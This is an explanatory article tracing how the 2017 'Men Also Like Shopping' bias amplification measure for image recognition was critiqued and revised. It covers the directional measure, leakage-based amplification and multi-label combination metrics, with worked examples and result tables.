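# How the Bias Amplification Measure from "Men Also Like Shopping" Was Criticised and Revised

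## The 2017 measure and what it found

Bias amplification is the tendency of a machine-learning model to link a social group with a label more strongly than its training data do. For example, a model amplifies bias if women appear in two thirds of its training photographs of cooking, but it identifies women in five sixths of the new photographs it labels as cooking. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way to measure this effect in image recognition, and most of the later debate concerns its formula.

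Jieyu Zhao, Tianlu Wang, Vicente Ordonez and Kai-Wei Chang of the University of Virginia and Mark Yatskar of the University of Washington wrote "Men Also Like Shopping". They presented it at EMNLP, a conference on natural language processing, where it won the 2017 award for best long paper.

"Men Also Like Shopping" started from the fact that recognition systems exploit correlations between labels, which usually helps. A blurred object in a cooking scene, for example, is probably a spatula. But the same reasoning can lead a system to label a person as a woman because the scene shows cooking. The paper examined whether models trained on gender-skewed photographs merely reproduce the skew or exaggerate it, and whether a correction could undo the exaggeration without making the models less accurate.

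In this literature, the *protected attribute* is the group label under study, here gender. The *task label* is what the model is meant to recognise, such as an object or an activity.

### The datasets and their gender labels

The study used two image collections, imSitu for activities and COCO for objects. *Commonly Uncommon* (Yatskar, Ordonez and colleagues, 2016) describes imSitu as about 125,000 images covering more than 500 activities. Each image is labelled with a verb and a set of roles, each filled by a noun. In one photograph of carrying, for example, the agent (whoever performs the activity) is a man, the item is a baby and the place is outside. imSitu therefore already contained a gender label wherever an annotator had entered "man" or "woman" as the agent. Zhao and colleagues dropped verbs that mostly do not involve people, such as "wagging", which left 212 verbs and roughly 60,000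 images.

COCO consists of Flickr photographs labelled with 80 types of object. Its object labels do not distinguish men from women, so Zhao and colleagues took gender from the captions. Chen, Fang and colleagues had collected these for *Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015), using workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to write five captions per image. They told the workers to describe all the important parts of the scene and gave no instruction about gender. If any of the five captions contained the word "man" or "woman", Zhao and colleagues gave the image that label, and they discarded images whose captions mentioned both. They also removed objects that appeared with a man or woman fewer than 100 times in the training set, which left 66 objects.

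Both procedures record gender as annotators perceived it, in two categories, as the authors acknowledged. Men outnumber women in both collections. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Tianlu Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up by the same five people that derived gender the same way, reported 16,225 training images of men and 6,601 of women in COCO, and 14,199 of men and 10,102 of women in imSitu.

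### Predicting gender and task together

The 2017 models were conditional random fields (CRFs), which score whole combinations of labels and output the highest-scoring one. For imSitu, a combination's score is the sum of one score for the verb and one for each role and noun given that verb. The model therefore learned separate weights for "cooking with a woman as agent" and "cooking with a man as agent". The COCO model similarly added a score for the person's gender to a score for each object paired with that gender.

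A neural network extracts features from the image, and every score depends on these features. Each score also includes a constant that is the same for every photograph, so the model can directly store how common a pairing was in training. When the visual evidence is weak, that stored frequency can determine the answer.

This design matters because the measure needs both a predicted gender and a predicted task label for every image. The measure cannot be computed for a model that predicts only the activity.

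### The formula

The *bias score* of a task label *o* towards a group *g* is the share of the examples with that label that belong to the group:

b(o, g) = c(o, g) ÷ [sum of c(o, g′) over all groups g′]

Here c(o, g) is the number of times the label and the group occur together. With two groups, a score of 0.5 means men and women appear equally often with the label.

Zhao and colleagues computed the score twice, once from the human labels on the training set and once from the model's predictions on images it had not seen. For cooking, the score towards women was 0.66 in training and 0.84 in the predictions, an amplification of 0.84 − 0.66 = 0.18. In the paper's abstract, cooking is described as "over 33% more likely" to involve women in training, with the disparity growing to 68% in the predictions. Those percentages are gaps between the two groups' shares. Women fill 84% of the predicted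 agent roles and men 16%, a difference of 68 points.

To get one number for a whole model, the authors averaged these differences:

mean amplification = (1 ÷ |O|) × [sum of b_pred(o, g) − b_train(o, g)], over all pairs where b_train(o, g) > 1 ÷ |G|

|O| is the number of task labels and |G| the number of groups. The condition at the end restricts the sum to pairs already skewed towards the group in training. With two groups the cut-off is 0.5, so each label enters once, through whichever gender is in the majority. The figures that the paper gives for three of the imSitu verbs show the arithmetic:

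| Verb | Majority group in training | Training score | Predicted score | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | Women | 0.660 | 0.840 | 0.180 |
| Serving | Women | 0.598 | 0.878 | 0.280 |
| Tuning | Men | 0.878 | 1.000 | 0.122 |

If these were the only labels, mean amplification would be 0.582 ÷ 3 = 0.194. A label whose predictions moved back towards an even split would contribute a negative number to the average. Jia, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization*, write the same quantity as a signed difference in the share of men. For serving, that share falls from 0.402 to 0.122, a change of −0.280. The sign is then reversed because women were the majority in training, which gives an amplification of 0.280.

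A score of zero means that the model's predictions match the gender ratio in the training data, not that they are balanced between men and women. A model that predicted women in 66% of cooking images, the same share as in the training data, would score zero for cooking. The predicted score depends only on the model's own labels, so the count for cooking includes every image that the model labelled as cooking, even wrongly. When Yatskar and colleagues tested the baseline CRF on the full set of imSitu activities, its top verb was correct for only about 32% of development images. The measure also uses only the model's top answer, as Jia and colleagues pointed out, so a photograph on which the model slightly favours "woman" counts the same as one on which it is nearly certain.

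The comparison assumes that the training and evaluation images come from the same distribution. If the evaluation set contained more female cooks, the score would rise even with no fault in the model. The evaluation set must also be large enough to give stable ratios. Nobody has to label the evaluation images, since the measure compares training labels with predictions. Angelina Wang and Russakovsky (2021) later disputed the formula in *Directional Bias Amplification*, naming it BiasAmp_MALS after the original paper's title, but still counted not needing these labels among its attractions.

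### Skew, amplification and the link between them

Zhao and colleagues made four claims, and each could be true or false without the others:

- Both datasets are heavily skewed by gender.
- Models trained on them amplify the skew.
- Amplification is greater for labels that were more skewed to begin with.
- A correction can remove much of the amplification at almost no cost in accuracy.

The evidence of gender skew comes from counting training labels and involves no model. In imSitu, 64.6% of verbs leaned towards men, with an average bias score of 0.707, and 46.95% of verbs scored at least 0.7 towards either gender. Driving, shooting and coaching leaned heavily towards men, while shopping, microwaving and washing leaned towards women. In COCO, 86.6% of objects leaned towards men, but the average score was lower, at 0.65. Objects such as snowboards and boats tended to appear with men, while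 knives, forks and spoons tended to appear with women.

"Men Also Like Shopping" measured amplification by applying the trained models to development sets and test sets, two separate groups of images held back from training. On the development sets, mean amplification was 0.050 for imSitu. For COCO, it was 0.036 according to the paper's text and 0.032 according to its results table. On the test sets, it was 0.042 for imSitu and 0.040 for COCO.

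Amplification varied widely around these averages. Only 45.75% of imSitu verbs showed any amplification, so the positive mean came from large rises in a minority of verbs. On COCO, 65.67% of objects showed amplification, and the scores of "keyboard" and "mouse" towards men each rose by more than 0.100.

The link between amplification and initial skew rests on a comparison of averages. Labels with a training bias above 0.7 had a mean amplification of 0.072 on imSitu and 0.081 on COCO, well above the overall means. Those labels make up nearly half of the imSitu verbs, so the remaining verbs must have averaged only about 0.03. The pattern is more notable because strongly skewed labels have less room to rise. Tuning, for example, began at 0.878 and rose by 0.122, the most it could. There are large exceptions, however, such as serving, which was close to balanced in training but rose more than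 cooking.

### Reducing Bias Amplification

The authors called their correction Reducing Bias Amplification, or RBA. It adjusts the trained model's predictions, without changing the model, so that the gender ratio for each label stays within 0.05 of its training value. Men are 33% of cooks in the imSitu training set, so the target range for their predicted share is 28% to 38%.

No single image can satisfy or break such a rule, because the ratio is a property of the whole evaluation set. Choosing the labels for thousands of images at once, subject to hundreds of these limits, is a very large optimisation problem. The authors made it tractable with Lagrangian relaxation, a standard technique that replaces hard limits with adjustable penalties. The procedure runs as follows:

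1. Set a penalty of zero for every limit and let the model label each image as usual.
2. Count the gender ratio for each label over the whole set.
3. Wherever a ratio falls outside its band, raise the penalty in proportion to the violation.
4. Label every image again with the penalties included in the scores, and repeat until all ratios comply or 100 rounds have passed.

Cooking provides an example of how a penalty works. The requirement that men make up at least 28% of cooks is equivalent to 0.28 × women − 0.72 × men ≤ 0, where "women" and "men" are the numbers of cooks predicted to be each. Suppose the model predicts 84 women and 16 men. The left side is then 23.52 − 11.52 = 12, which exceeds the limit by 12. "Men Also Like Shopping" used a step size of 0.1, so the first penalty is 1.2. In the next round, the score for "cooking, man" rises by 0.72 × 1.2 on every image and the score for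 "cooking, woman" falls by 0.28 × 1.2, which shifts the gap between them by 1.2. The prediction changes to "man" on images where "woman" had led by less than 1.2, and stays "woman" where the lead was larger.

If the procedure ends with every limit satisfied, the result is provably the best-scoring set of labels that obeys the limits. The authors found that this rarely happens in practice. Their results were:

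| Dataset and split | Labels outside the margin, before → after | Mean amplification, before → after | Accuracy (%), before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| imSitu, development | 154 → 107 | 0.050 → 0.024 | 24.07 → 23.97 |
| imSitu, test | 149 → 102 | 0.042 → 0.025 | 24.14 → 24.01 |
| COCO, development | 40 → 24 | 0.032 → 0.022 | 45.27 → 45.19 |
| COCO, test | 38 → 16 | 0.040 → 0.021 | 45.40 → 45.38 |

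On the test sets, RBA cut amplification by 40.5% on imSitu and 47.5% on COCO. Accuracy fell by 0.13 points on imSitu and 0.02 points on COCO. For imSitu, accuracy is the share of semantic roles filled correctly under the right verb, and for COCO it is mean average precision, a standard score for object recognition.

The small loss of accuracy is more informative than the reduction in measured bias. RBA pushes predictions towards the training ratios, and the measure scores their distance from those same ratios, so some improvement was close to guaranteed. Even so, 102 of the 212 imSitu verbs were still outside the margin on the test set after the correction, and the predicted share of men among cooks had risen only from 16% to 20%. RBA struggled most with labels that had little skew in training. "Men Also Like Shopping" suggests that this is probably because the bias in those cases lies in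 the images themselves, where a penalty that is the same for every photograph has little effect.

Zhao and colleagues tested only CRFs, and wrote that it was unclear whether other kinds of predictor would amplify bias more or less. They also noted that they had presented "only one method for measuring bias", and called for work on how the choices of measure, predictor and correction affect one another.

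## The 2021 critique of base rates, direction and thresholds

Angelina Wang and Russakovsky, both of Princeton University, re-examined the measure in a paper for the 2021 International Conference on Machine Learning. They kept the idea of bias amplification but rewrote the formula.

Wang and Russakovsky kept the idea of measuring bias amplification because common fairness measures often cannot distinguish a model that exaggerates a stereotype from one that weakens it. They gave the example of a dataset in which 30 of 40 women are painting, but only 10 of 40 men. Suppose one classifier labels all 40 women as painting, and another labels only 20 women as painting, all of whom are. Both classify every man correctly. Each classifier makes ten errors, all on women, so the gap in accuracy between women and men is the same for both. But the first strengthens the link between women and painting while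 the second weakens it, so a measure of bias amplification should give them scores with opposite signs.

Wang and Russakovsky found three faults in the 2017 formula: it counts only positive correlations, does not account for base rates, and merges two directions of error. They explained these faults with small invented examples, then looked for them in the COCO predictions that Zhao and colleagues had released.

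### Negative correlations

Because the 2017 measure counts only pairs already skewed towards a group, it can miss the change when a group rarely has a label and the model makes it rarer still. Wang and Russakovsky illustrated this with three groups:

| Group | People | With the label in the data | With the label in the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 20 | 30 |

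The model exaggerates two patterns. Members of group 2 seldom have the label, and the model never gives it to them. Most members of group 3 have the label, and the model gives it to all of them. But the measure includes only group 1, because no other group has more than a third of the positive examples. Group 1's share is 40 out of 70 in both the labels and the predictions, so the score is zero.

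With two groups the problem is milder, because any share one group loses goes to the other, but the scores can still be inconsistent. Without group 3, group 1 has 40 of the 50 positive examples, a share of 0.8. A model that withholds the label from everyone in group 2 raises that share to 40 out of 40, for a score of 0.2. A model that gives the label to everyone in group 1 raises it to 50 out of 60, for a score of 0.033. The first score is six times the second, although each model mislabels ten people in a group of 50.

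### Base rates

A base rate is how common a group or label is in the whole dataset. The 2017 measure takes no account of it when deciding which group a label is linked to. In Wang and Russakovsky's example, one group is three times the size of the other:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Without the label | 60 | 10 |
| With the label | 30 | 20 |
| Rate of the label in the data | 30 ÷ 90 = 33% | 20 ÷ 30 = 67% |
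| Rate of the label in the predictions | 0% | 100% |

A member of group 2 is twice as likely to have the label as a member of group 1. But group 1 is so much larger that it has 30 of the 50 positive examples. Group 1's bias score is 30/50, or 0.6, which is above the cut-off of 0.5, so the 2017 measure treats the label as linked to group 1.

The model in the last row exaggerates the true correlation as far as possible. It gives the label to all 30 members of group 2 and to nobody in group 1. Group 1's share of the predicted positives is 0 ÷ 30 = 0, so the measure is 0 − 0.6 = −0.6, which is a large reduction in bias by the 2017 formula.

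This error occurs whenever a group's bias score falls between 0.5, an even split, and the group's share of the whole dataset, which is 0.75 here. In COCO, which has about 2.5 times as many men as women, men's share is roughly 0.71.

Ovens fall inside the range. Men account for 56% of the COCO images with an oven, so the 2017 measure counts ovens as male-linked. But men and ovens appear together in 1.03% of images, compared with the 1.29% expected if the two were unrelated, so men are under-represented with ovens. The model exaggerated this pattern, since the male share among its predicted ovens was 0.10 below the training figure. The 2017 measure recorded this change as −0.10, a reduction in bias.

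The fault probably affects many COCO objects besides ovens. Zhao and colleagues reported that 86.6% of COCO objects leaned towards men, but only 37.9% had a male share of at least 0.7. Roughly half of the objects therefore lay between 0.5 and 0.7, where the formula links an object to men even though men appear with it less often than they do in the dataset overall. The affected range is much narrower in imSitu, from 0.5 to about 0.58, because men make up about 58% of the people. The fault does not affect the cooking example, since women are 66% of the cooks in imSitu but only about 42% of the people.

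### Two directions of error

A model can over-predict the combination "woman, painting" in two ways. It can wrongly label a woman as painting because she is a woman, which is attribute-to-task amplification. It can also label a man who is painting as a woman because he is painting, which is task-to-attribute amplification. The 2017 measure cannot separate these errors because it does not compare predictions with true labels. They need different remedies because the first is an error in recognising the activity and the second is an error in recognising gender.

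Keyboards were one of the 2017 paper's examples of amplification. Men's share was 0.70 in training and 0.83 in the predictions. Wang and Russakovsky separated the two directions:

- Among images of men, 0.32% contained a keyboard, but the model predicted one in only 0.20%.
- Among images that really contained a keyboard, 70% showed a man, but the model predicted "man" for 78%.

The model missed keyboards in pictures of men and labelled too many keyboard users as men. Wang and Russakovsky concluded that the amplification appeared to come from the gender predictor, not the object detector.

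That conclusion is reasonable, though the figures do not fully establish it. Men's share rose by 13 points, and gender errors on images that did contain keyboards account for 8 of them. The other 5 depend on which images the model labelled as keyboards. If the model missed keyboards even more often in pictures of women than in pictures of men, that would also have raised men's share, but the paper does not report the rate for women.

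### The directional formula

Wang and Russakovsky called their replacement BiasAmp→. In the notation used above for the 2017 measure, with task labels *o* and groups *g*, it is:

BiasAmp→ = [1 ÷ (|G| × |O|)] × [sum of s(o, g) × Δ(o, g) over all pairs]

The sign s(o, g) is +1 if the group and label occur together in the training set more often than chance would predict, that is, if P(g and o) > P(g) × P(o). Otherwise it is −1. The change Δ(o, g) has two versions, which produce two separate scores:

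- **Attribute-to-task:** the share of people in group *g* for whom the model predicts *o*, minus the share who really have *o*.
- **Task-to-attribute:** the share of images with label *o* for which the model predicts *g*, minus the share that really show *g*.

The 2021 measure fixes the first fault by summing over every pair and reversing the sign for negative correlations. It accounts for base rates by comparing how often each pair occurs with what chance would produce. It separates the two directions by calculating each change among people or images with a given true label.

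In the base-rate example, the label is negatively correlated with group 1 and positively correlated with group 2. The attribute-to-task calculation is:

- Group 1: the rate falls from 1/3 to 0, so Δ = −1/3. The sign is −1, and the contribution is +1/3.
- Group 2: the rate rises from 2/3 to 1, so Δ = +1/3. The sign is +1, and the contribution is +1/3.

The average is +0.33, compared with −0.6 on the 2017 measure. The task-to-attribute score is zero because the model in the example always identifies the group correctly. The three-group example, which scored zero on the old measure, has an attribute-to-task score of 0.178. The two models that scored 0.2 and 0.033 now both score 0.1.

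Unlike the 2017 measure, the new formula requires labels for the evaluation images. But its attribute-to-task score does not require the model to predict gender, so researchers can apply it to a classifier that recognises only objects or activities.

Wang and Russakovsky advised comparing scores only within one direction and on one dataset. The two directions have very different scales. For example, keyboards appear in about 0.3% of images of men, so a model that missed every one would lower that rate by only 0.3 percentage points, while the share of keyboard users labelled as men can easily move by several percentage points. They also noted that the arrow in the measure's name does not imply causation.

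### The decision threshold

The COCO reanalysis also examined the model's decision threshold, the score above which an output counts as a positive prediction. The 2017 model predicted "man" for 75.6% of images, but only 71.2% showed a man. Wang and Russakovsky used a separate validation set to adjust the threshold so that the predicted share of men matched the true share. On the test set, amplification, as measured by the 2017 metric, fell from 0.040 to 0.001. RBA, the 2017 correction, had reduced it only to 0.021.

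The adjustment only made the model predict "man" less often and did not involve the objects. Most of the average amplification reported for COCO in 2017 therefore seems to reflect a general over-prediction of men rather than a separate exaggeration for each object.

A rough calculation shows why such a simple change had so large an effect. The 2017 measure treated about 87% of objects as male-linked. If the change lowered men's share by the same 4.4 points for every object, each of these objects' scores would fall by 0.044, and the scores of the remaining 13% would rise by the same amount. The average would fall by about 0.032, which is most of the observed drop of 0.039.

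The adjusted model may still have amplified bias. Its score of 0.001 is an average in which negative scores can offset positive ones, and the formula gives some of those scores the wrong sign. For example, predicting fewer men would tend to lower the male share among predicted ovens even further. That would strengthen the link between women and ovens, but the 2017 measure would count it as another reduction in bias. Wang and Russakovsky reported the effect of the new threshold only on the 2017 measure and only for COCO, so their results don't show how much amplification remained in each direction or what the same adjustment would do on imSitu.

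They recommended choosing thresholds this way instead of defaulting to 0.5, and did so in their own experiments. They also considered averaging amplification over all possible thresholds, but decided against it because a deployed system often has to give a definite answer.

### Hiding the people in the photographs

Wang and Russakovsky tested whether the new measure could separate the two directions by training models on COCO photographs with the people hidden to different degrees. As more of the person is hidden, their appearance should have less influence on which objects the model predicts, so attribute-to-task amplification should fall. The model must also rely more on the surrounding objects to predict the person's gender, so task-to-attribute amplification should rise.

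They used a standard neural network, VGG16, to predict gender and the same 66 objects as in 2017. They trained it five times on the original images, five times with a noisy mask over the people and five times with a full mask. The results, with 95% confidence intervals, were:

| Measure | Original images | Noisy mask | Full mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 measure | 0.0101 ± 0.0040 | 0.0141 ± 0.0080 | 0.0193 ± 0.0055 |
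| Attribute-to-task | 0.0009 ± 0.0017 | −0.0042 ± 0.0014 | −0.0051 ± 0.0019 |
| Task-to-attribute | 0.0267 ± 0.0127 | 0.0425 ± 0.0089 | 0.0491 ± 0.0092 |

Both directional scores moved as expected. The 2017 measure rose as the masks hid more of each person. The directional scores suggest that this increase came from the model's gender predictions, while its object predictions became slightly less stereotyped. A researcher using only the 2017 measure might conclude that masking had made the model more biased overall.

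Some of these differences are too small to be certain. Wang and Russakovsky acknowledged that the intervals for the noisy and full masks overlap in both directions. Even for the 2017 measure, the intervals for the original images and the full mask overlap slightly. The clearest result is that attribute-to-task amplification falls once any mask is applied, but only by about half a percentage point.

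The averages also hide large differences between objects. For keyboards, task-to-attribute amplification rose from 1.6 percentage points on the original images to 31.2 with a full mask. For handbags, it fell from 7.9 to 3.0. Masking people thus made the model much more likely to guess gender from a keyboard, but apparently not from a handbag.

### Whether a model should predict gender

If task-to-attribute amplification comes from predicting gender, a developer can eliminate it by building a model that does not predict gender. Wang and Russakovsky argued that few applications need such predictions. An image-captioning system could write "person" instead of "man" or "woman", although they acknowledged that the right choice depends on how people will use the captions.

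Wang and Russakovsky illustrated the alternative with the Equalizer, a captioning model that Hendricks and colleagues introduced in "Women Also Snowboard" (2018) to make gendered words more accurate. In one photograph, an ordinary captioning model described a woman with a baby elephant as a man. The Equalizer called her a woman but added a bikini that was not there. In another, the ordinary model mistook a woman at a market for a man but correctly mentioned the bananas on sale. The Equalizer got her gender right but described her as holding an umbrella instead of mentioning the bananas. In these cases, the Equalizer reduced task-to-attribute amplification but increased attribute-to-task amplification. Wang and Russakovsky showed four captions and gave no overall rates, so the examples show that the trade-off can happen but not how often.

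Even when a model does not predict gender, researchers still need gender labels to find out whether it recognises objects or activities differently for men and women. Wang and Russakovsky suggested that these labels should ideally come from the people in the images.

### Variation between training runs

The masking experiment used five training runs per condition because bias amplification can vary considerably between models that are equally accurate. Training usually rewards a model for accuracy, not any particular pattern of errors, so two runs that differ only in their random starting point can reach the same accuracy while making different mistakes. Statisticians call the existence of many equally good models the Rashomon effect.

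Wang and Russakovsky demonstrated it on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They trained three types of neural network, five times each, to predict whether a person was young or had a big nose, and measured attribute-to-task amplification by gender. The networks ranked consistently on accuracy, but their confidence intervals for amplification overlapped so much that the researchers could not say which type was fairer. The intervals also overlapped too much for the difference in false positive rates between men and women, another common fairness measure. When the researchers varied the ratio of majority examples, such as young women, to minority examples, such as young men, in the training data, the differences in amplification were large enough to support a conclusion.

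Wang and Russakovsky looked at 48 fairness papers from three leading conferences and found that 25 reported at least one fairness result without error bars to show this variation. The 2017 paper also gave its amplification scores without confidence intervals. In the masking experiment, the intervals for the 2017 measure were as wide as ±0.008, a fifth of the 0.040 that Zhao and colleagues reported for the COCO test set. That experiment used a different model, so it is only a rough guide to the uncertainty in the 2017 scores. Researchers who cannot retrain a model can still estimate some of the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the test images, a technique called bootstrapping.

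### Reception by the 2017 authors

Wang and Russakovsky thanked Zhao and colleagues for releasing the code and model outputs from "Men Also Like Shopping" and for answering questions, which had made the reanalysis possible. Vicente Ordonez, a co-author of the 2017 paper, later co-wrote the survey *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* with six other researchers (Dehdashtian, He and colleagues, 2024). They credit the 2017 paper with introducing the term "bias amplification" and write that the directional version "further refines" the measure by accounting for base rates. The survey's short passage on bias amplification does not discuss the keyboard or threshold results.

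## Amplification that counts of label pairs miss

The 2017 measure and the directional measure both count how often a group appears with a single label. If men and women appear equally often with every label in the training data, these counts show no bias to amplify. The 2017 measure leaves out evenly split labels, so it is always zero on exactly balanced data. The directional measure gives both groups the same sign, so one group's gain cancels the other's loss in the task-to-attribute direction. A model trained on balanced data may still treat men and women differently, because photographs contain many things that nobody has labelled.

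### Leakage

"Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough", which appeared at the 2019 International Conference on Computer Vision, measures bias by how easily a classifier can guess gender. Tianlu Wang and colleagues trained a second classifier, called an attacker, to guess the gender of the person in a photograph without seeing the photograph. They defined two quantities:

- **Dataset leakage:** the percentage of images for which the attacker guesses correctly from the true task labels.
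- **Model leakage:** the percentage for which an attacker guesses correctly from a model's outputs for the same task.

They trained and tested the attackers on equal numbers of men and women, so blind guessing would score 50%.

Subtracting dataset leakage directly from model leakage would be misleading, because a model's mistakes weaken the link between labels and gender. The researchers therefore changed true labels at random until they were as inaccurate as the model's predictions, then measured dataset leakage again. They matched accuracy by F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false labels. Bias amplification is model leakage minus this adjusted dataset leakage. A positive score means the model's outputs reveal more about gender than equally accurate labels with random mistakes do.

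For example, the attacker predicted gender correctly from the true COCO labels 67.72% of the time. Adding noise to the labels to match the model's accuracy reduced this to 60.35%. The attacker was correct 73.20% of the time when it used the model's outputs, so amplification was 73.20 − 60.35 = 12.85 percentage points.

### Results on balanced data

To create balanced data, Tianlu Wang and colleagues discarded images until each label appeared about equally often with men and women. They compared these models with models trained on the original data, both with and without gender as something to predict:

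| Training data and model | Dataset leakage | After adding noise | Model leakage | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original, also predicts gender | 67.72 | 60.35 | 73.20 | 12.85 |
| COCO, original, objects only | 67.72 | 60.53 | 70.46 | 9.93 |
| COCO, balanced, objects only | 53.15 | 52.85 | 63.22 | 10.37 |
| imSitu, original, also predicts gender | 68.26 | 56.58 | 78.43 | 21.85 |
| imSitu, original, activities only | 68.26 | 56.46 | 76.93 | 20.47 |
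| imSitu, balanced, activities only | 53.99 | 53.20 | 74.83 | 21.63 |

Amplification on COCO was 12.85 points with the original data and 10.37 with the balanced data. On imSitu, it was 21.85 and 21.63. But both figures for the original data come from models that also predicted gender. Among models that predicted only the task, amplification was slightly higher with the balanced data, by 0.44 points on COCO and 1.16 on imSitu. The 0.44-point difference is smaller than the margin of error on model leakage.

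Balancing made the models' outputs less revealing of gender. Model leakage fell by about 7 points on COCO and 2 on imSitu, but the adjusted dataset leakage fell by similar or larger amounts. The balanced COCO set was also much smaller, with 6,156 training images instead of 22,826, and average precision fell from 58.23 to 48.23. The experiment therefore changed the amount of data and the model's accuracy as well as the gender balance.

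Tianlu Wang and colleagues suggested that unlabelled features explain the remaining leakage. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of men and women cooking, and children often appear in the cooking scenes but are not labelled. A model may learn to treat a child as evidence of cooking. If children appear with women more often than with men across the whole dataset, the model will label too many women as cooking. Balancing the cooking labels would not prevent this, and researchers cannot balance unannotated features. The experiment did not test this explanation directly.

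RBA, the 2017 correction, did not reduce leakage amplification on COCO, which was 12.85 points before RBA and 13.15 after. This is probably because RBA corrects gender ratios label by label, while an attacker can use any pattern across the outputs. The researchers had more success with adversarial training, which penalises a network when a second network can guess gender from the first network's internal features. This reduced amplification in the same model to 4.81 points.

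### Continuous scores and yes-or-no labels

Part of the measured amplification may come from the different information given to the two attackers. The model leakage attacker received the model's raw, continuous scores, while the dataset leakage attacker received yes-or-no labels.

Raw scores can contain much more information than a single label. In the balanced imSitu data, the true label for a photograph is one verb, such as "cooking", which by design reveals almost nothing about gender. The model outputs a score for every verb. Two photographs could both have "cooking" as the top answer but different scores for "shaving" or "knitting", and an attacker could use those differences to guess gender. A model could therefore show amplification even if the labels it assigned were perfectly balanced.

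This is an inference from the experimental set-up. Tianlu Wang and colleagues did not report leakage from the model's yes-or-no predictions, so the size of the effect is unknown. But the difference in format does not make high leakage inevitable. After adversarial training on balanced COCO data, an attacker using raw scores guessed gender correctly only 54.91% of the time, 2.51 points above the adjusted baseline. The ordinary model's scores therefore contained extra information about gender, but that information may not have affected the labels a user would see.

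Later work sometimes describes the calculation differently. *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) describes model leakage as the dataset leakage calculation with predicted labels in place of true ones. If those predictions are yes-or-no labels, the two leakage values are directly comparable.

### Combinations of labels

Dora Zhao, Andrews and Xiang (2023), in *Men Also Do Laundry*, returned to counting, but counted combinations of labels as well as single ones. In imSitu, "unloading" and "indoors" are each associated with men, but the two together are associated with women. The men are mostly unloading packages outdoors, while the women are unloading laundry or dishes indoors. Combinations of labels are common in COCO, where 78.8% of images have more than one labelled object.

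Their main measure, Multi_MALS, adapts the 2017 formula. With *m* standing for a combination of one or more labels, it is:

Multi_MALS = (1 ÷ |M|) × [sum of |b_pred(m, g) − b_train(m, g)|], over all pairs where b_train(m, g) > 1 ÷ |G|

|M| is the number of combinations that occur in both the training and test data. Three labels can form seven combinations: three single labels, three pairs and one triple. The vertical bars around the difference mean that a fall counts the same as a rise. The researchers also report the variance of the changes, to show whether a few combinations account for most of the score, and define directional versions in the same way.

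They tested the idea on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They assigned half of the digits to each of two groups and used three corner pixels, each black or white, as the labels. Each white pixel appeared equally often with both groups, but some combinations did not:

| White pixels | Group 1's share in training | Group 1's share in predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Top left and bottom left | 0.80 | 0.92 |
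| Top left and top right | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Bottom left and top right | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| All three | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The 2017 measure and both directional scores were 0.0, while Multi_MALS was 9.2. Dora Zhao and colleagues multiply all scores by 100, so a score of 9.2 is an average change of 0.092. The example shows that measures based on single labels can miss amplification, but the researchers designed the data to produce that result. Unlike leakage, Multi_MALS cannot detect the effect of unlabelled features, such as the children in the cooking scenes.

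Counting combinations creates a new difficulty because many of them are rare. Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning*, objected that the formula gives a combination with a handful of images the same weight as one with thousands. Suppose a combination appears in four training images, three of which show men, and in four test images, two of which show men. Even if a model labelled every test image correctly, this combination would add 0.25 to the sum. Because the formula uses absolute values, chance differences in other combinations cannot cancel this one out.

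Dwivedi and colleagues tried excluding group-combination pairs that fell below a minimum count. On a version of COCO built around sports and kitchen objects, this reduced the variance for a standard model from 628.50 to 96.27 but barely changed the average score. For a model trained with their own correction method, the average fell from 7.88 to 0.73, so rare pairs had produced most of its score. Their proposed replacement, Scaled Bias Amplification, compares predictions with the true test labels. However, its formula divides by the square root of a combination's frequency, which gives rare combinations more weight.

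### A new test of the 2017 measure

Dora Zhao and colleagues also calculated the 2017 measure for newer models trained on the original, unbalanced data. They used ResNet-50, a standard neural network, and trained it five times per dataset. The results, with the 2017 measure in units of 0.01, were:

| | COCO | imSitu |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 measure, no correction | −0.6 ± 0.3 | 2.5 ± 0.1 |
| 2017 measure, with RBA | 3.8 ± 1.7 | −1.4 ± 0.3 |
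| Average precision (%), before → after RBA | 53.4 → 50.7 | 67.1 → 54.7 |

In the same units, the original study had reported bias amplification of 4.0 on the COCO test set and 4.2 on imSitu. The newer model still amplified bias on imSitu but slightly reduced it on COCO. RBA moved the COCO score further from zero and the imSitu score closer to it. It also reduced accuracy far more than in 2017, when the losses were 0.02 and 0.13 points, although the two studies measured imSitu accuracy differently.

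These results are not an exact replication. Dora Zhao and colleagues used ResNet-50 classifiers, whereas the 2017 models were conditional random fields. They also used a longer list of gendered words, including "boy", "lady" and "father", and kept 52 COCO objects instead of 66. For imSitu, they used 361 verbs instead of 212 and added a label for indoor or outdoor locations. Any of these changes could have affected the scores. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that amplification on COCO and the small performance loss from RBA depend on the set-up, but it does not show that the original calculations were wrong.

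In the benchmark, a correction could also improve one measure while worsening another. Data repair, which trains the model on a selected subset of the images, brought the 2017 score on COCO closest to zero, at 0.3, but raised Multi_MALS from 14.5 to 17.2.

### Rises and falls in bias

Averaging positive and negative changes can hide large effects. In another of Dora Zhao and colleagues' digit experiments, one model raised the bias score for one pixel by 0.61 and lowered it for another by 0.60, so the 2017 measure was approximately zero. Taking absolute values prevents this cancellation but also removes the distinction between increasing a bias and reducing it.

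Tokas, Nair and Kerner (*DPA*, 2024, revised 2025) objected that the directional version of the multi-attribute measure takes absolute values, which make the signs of the changes irrelevant. The measure therefore reduces to the average size of the changes, even though it still appears to distinguish positive from negative correlations.

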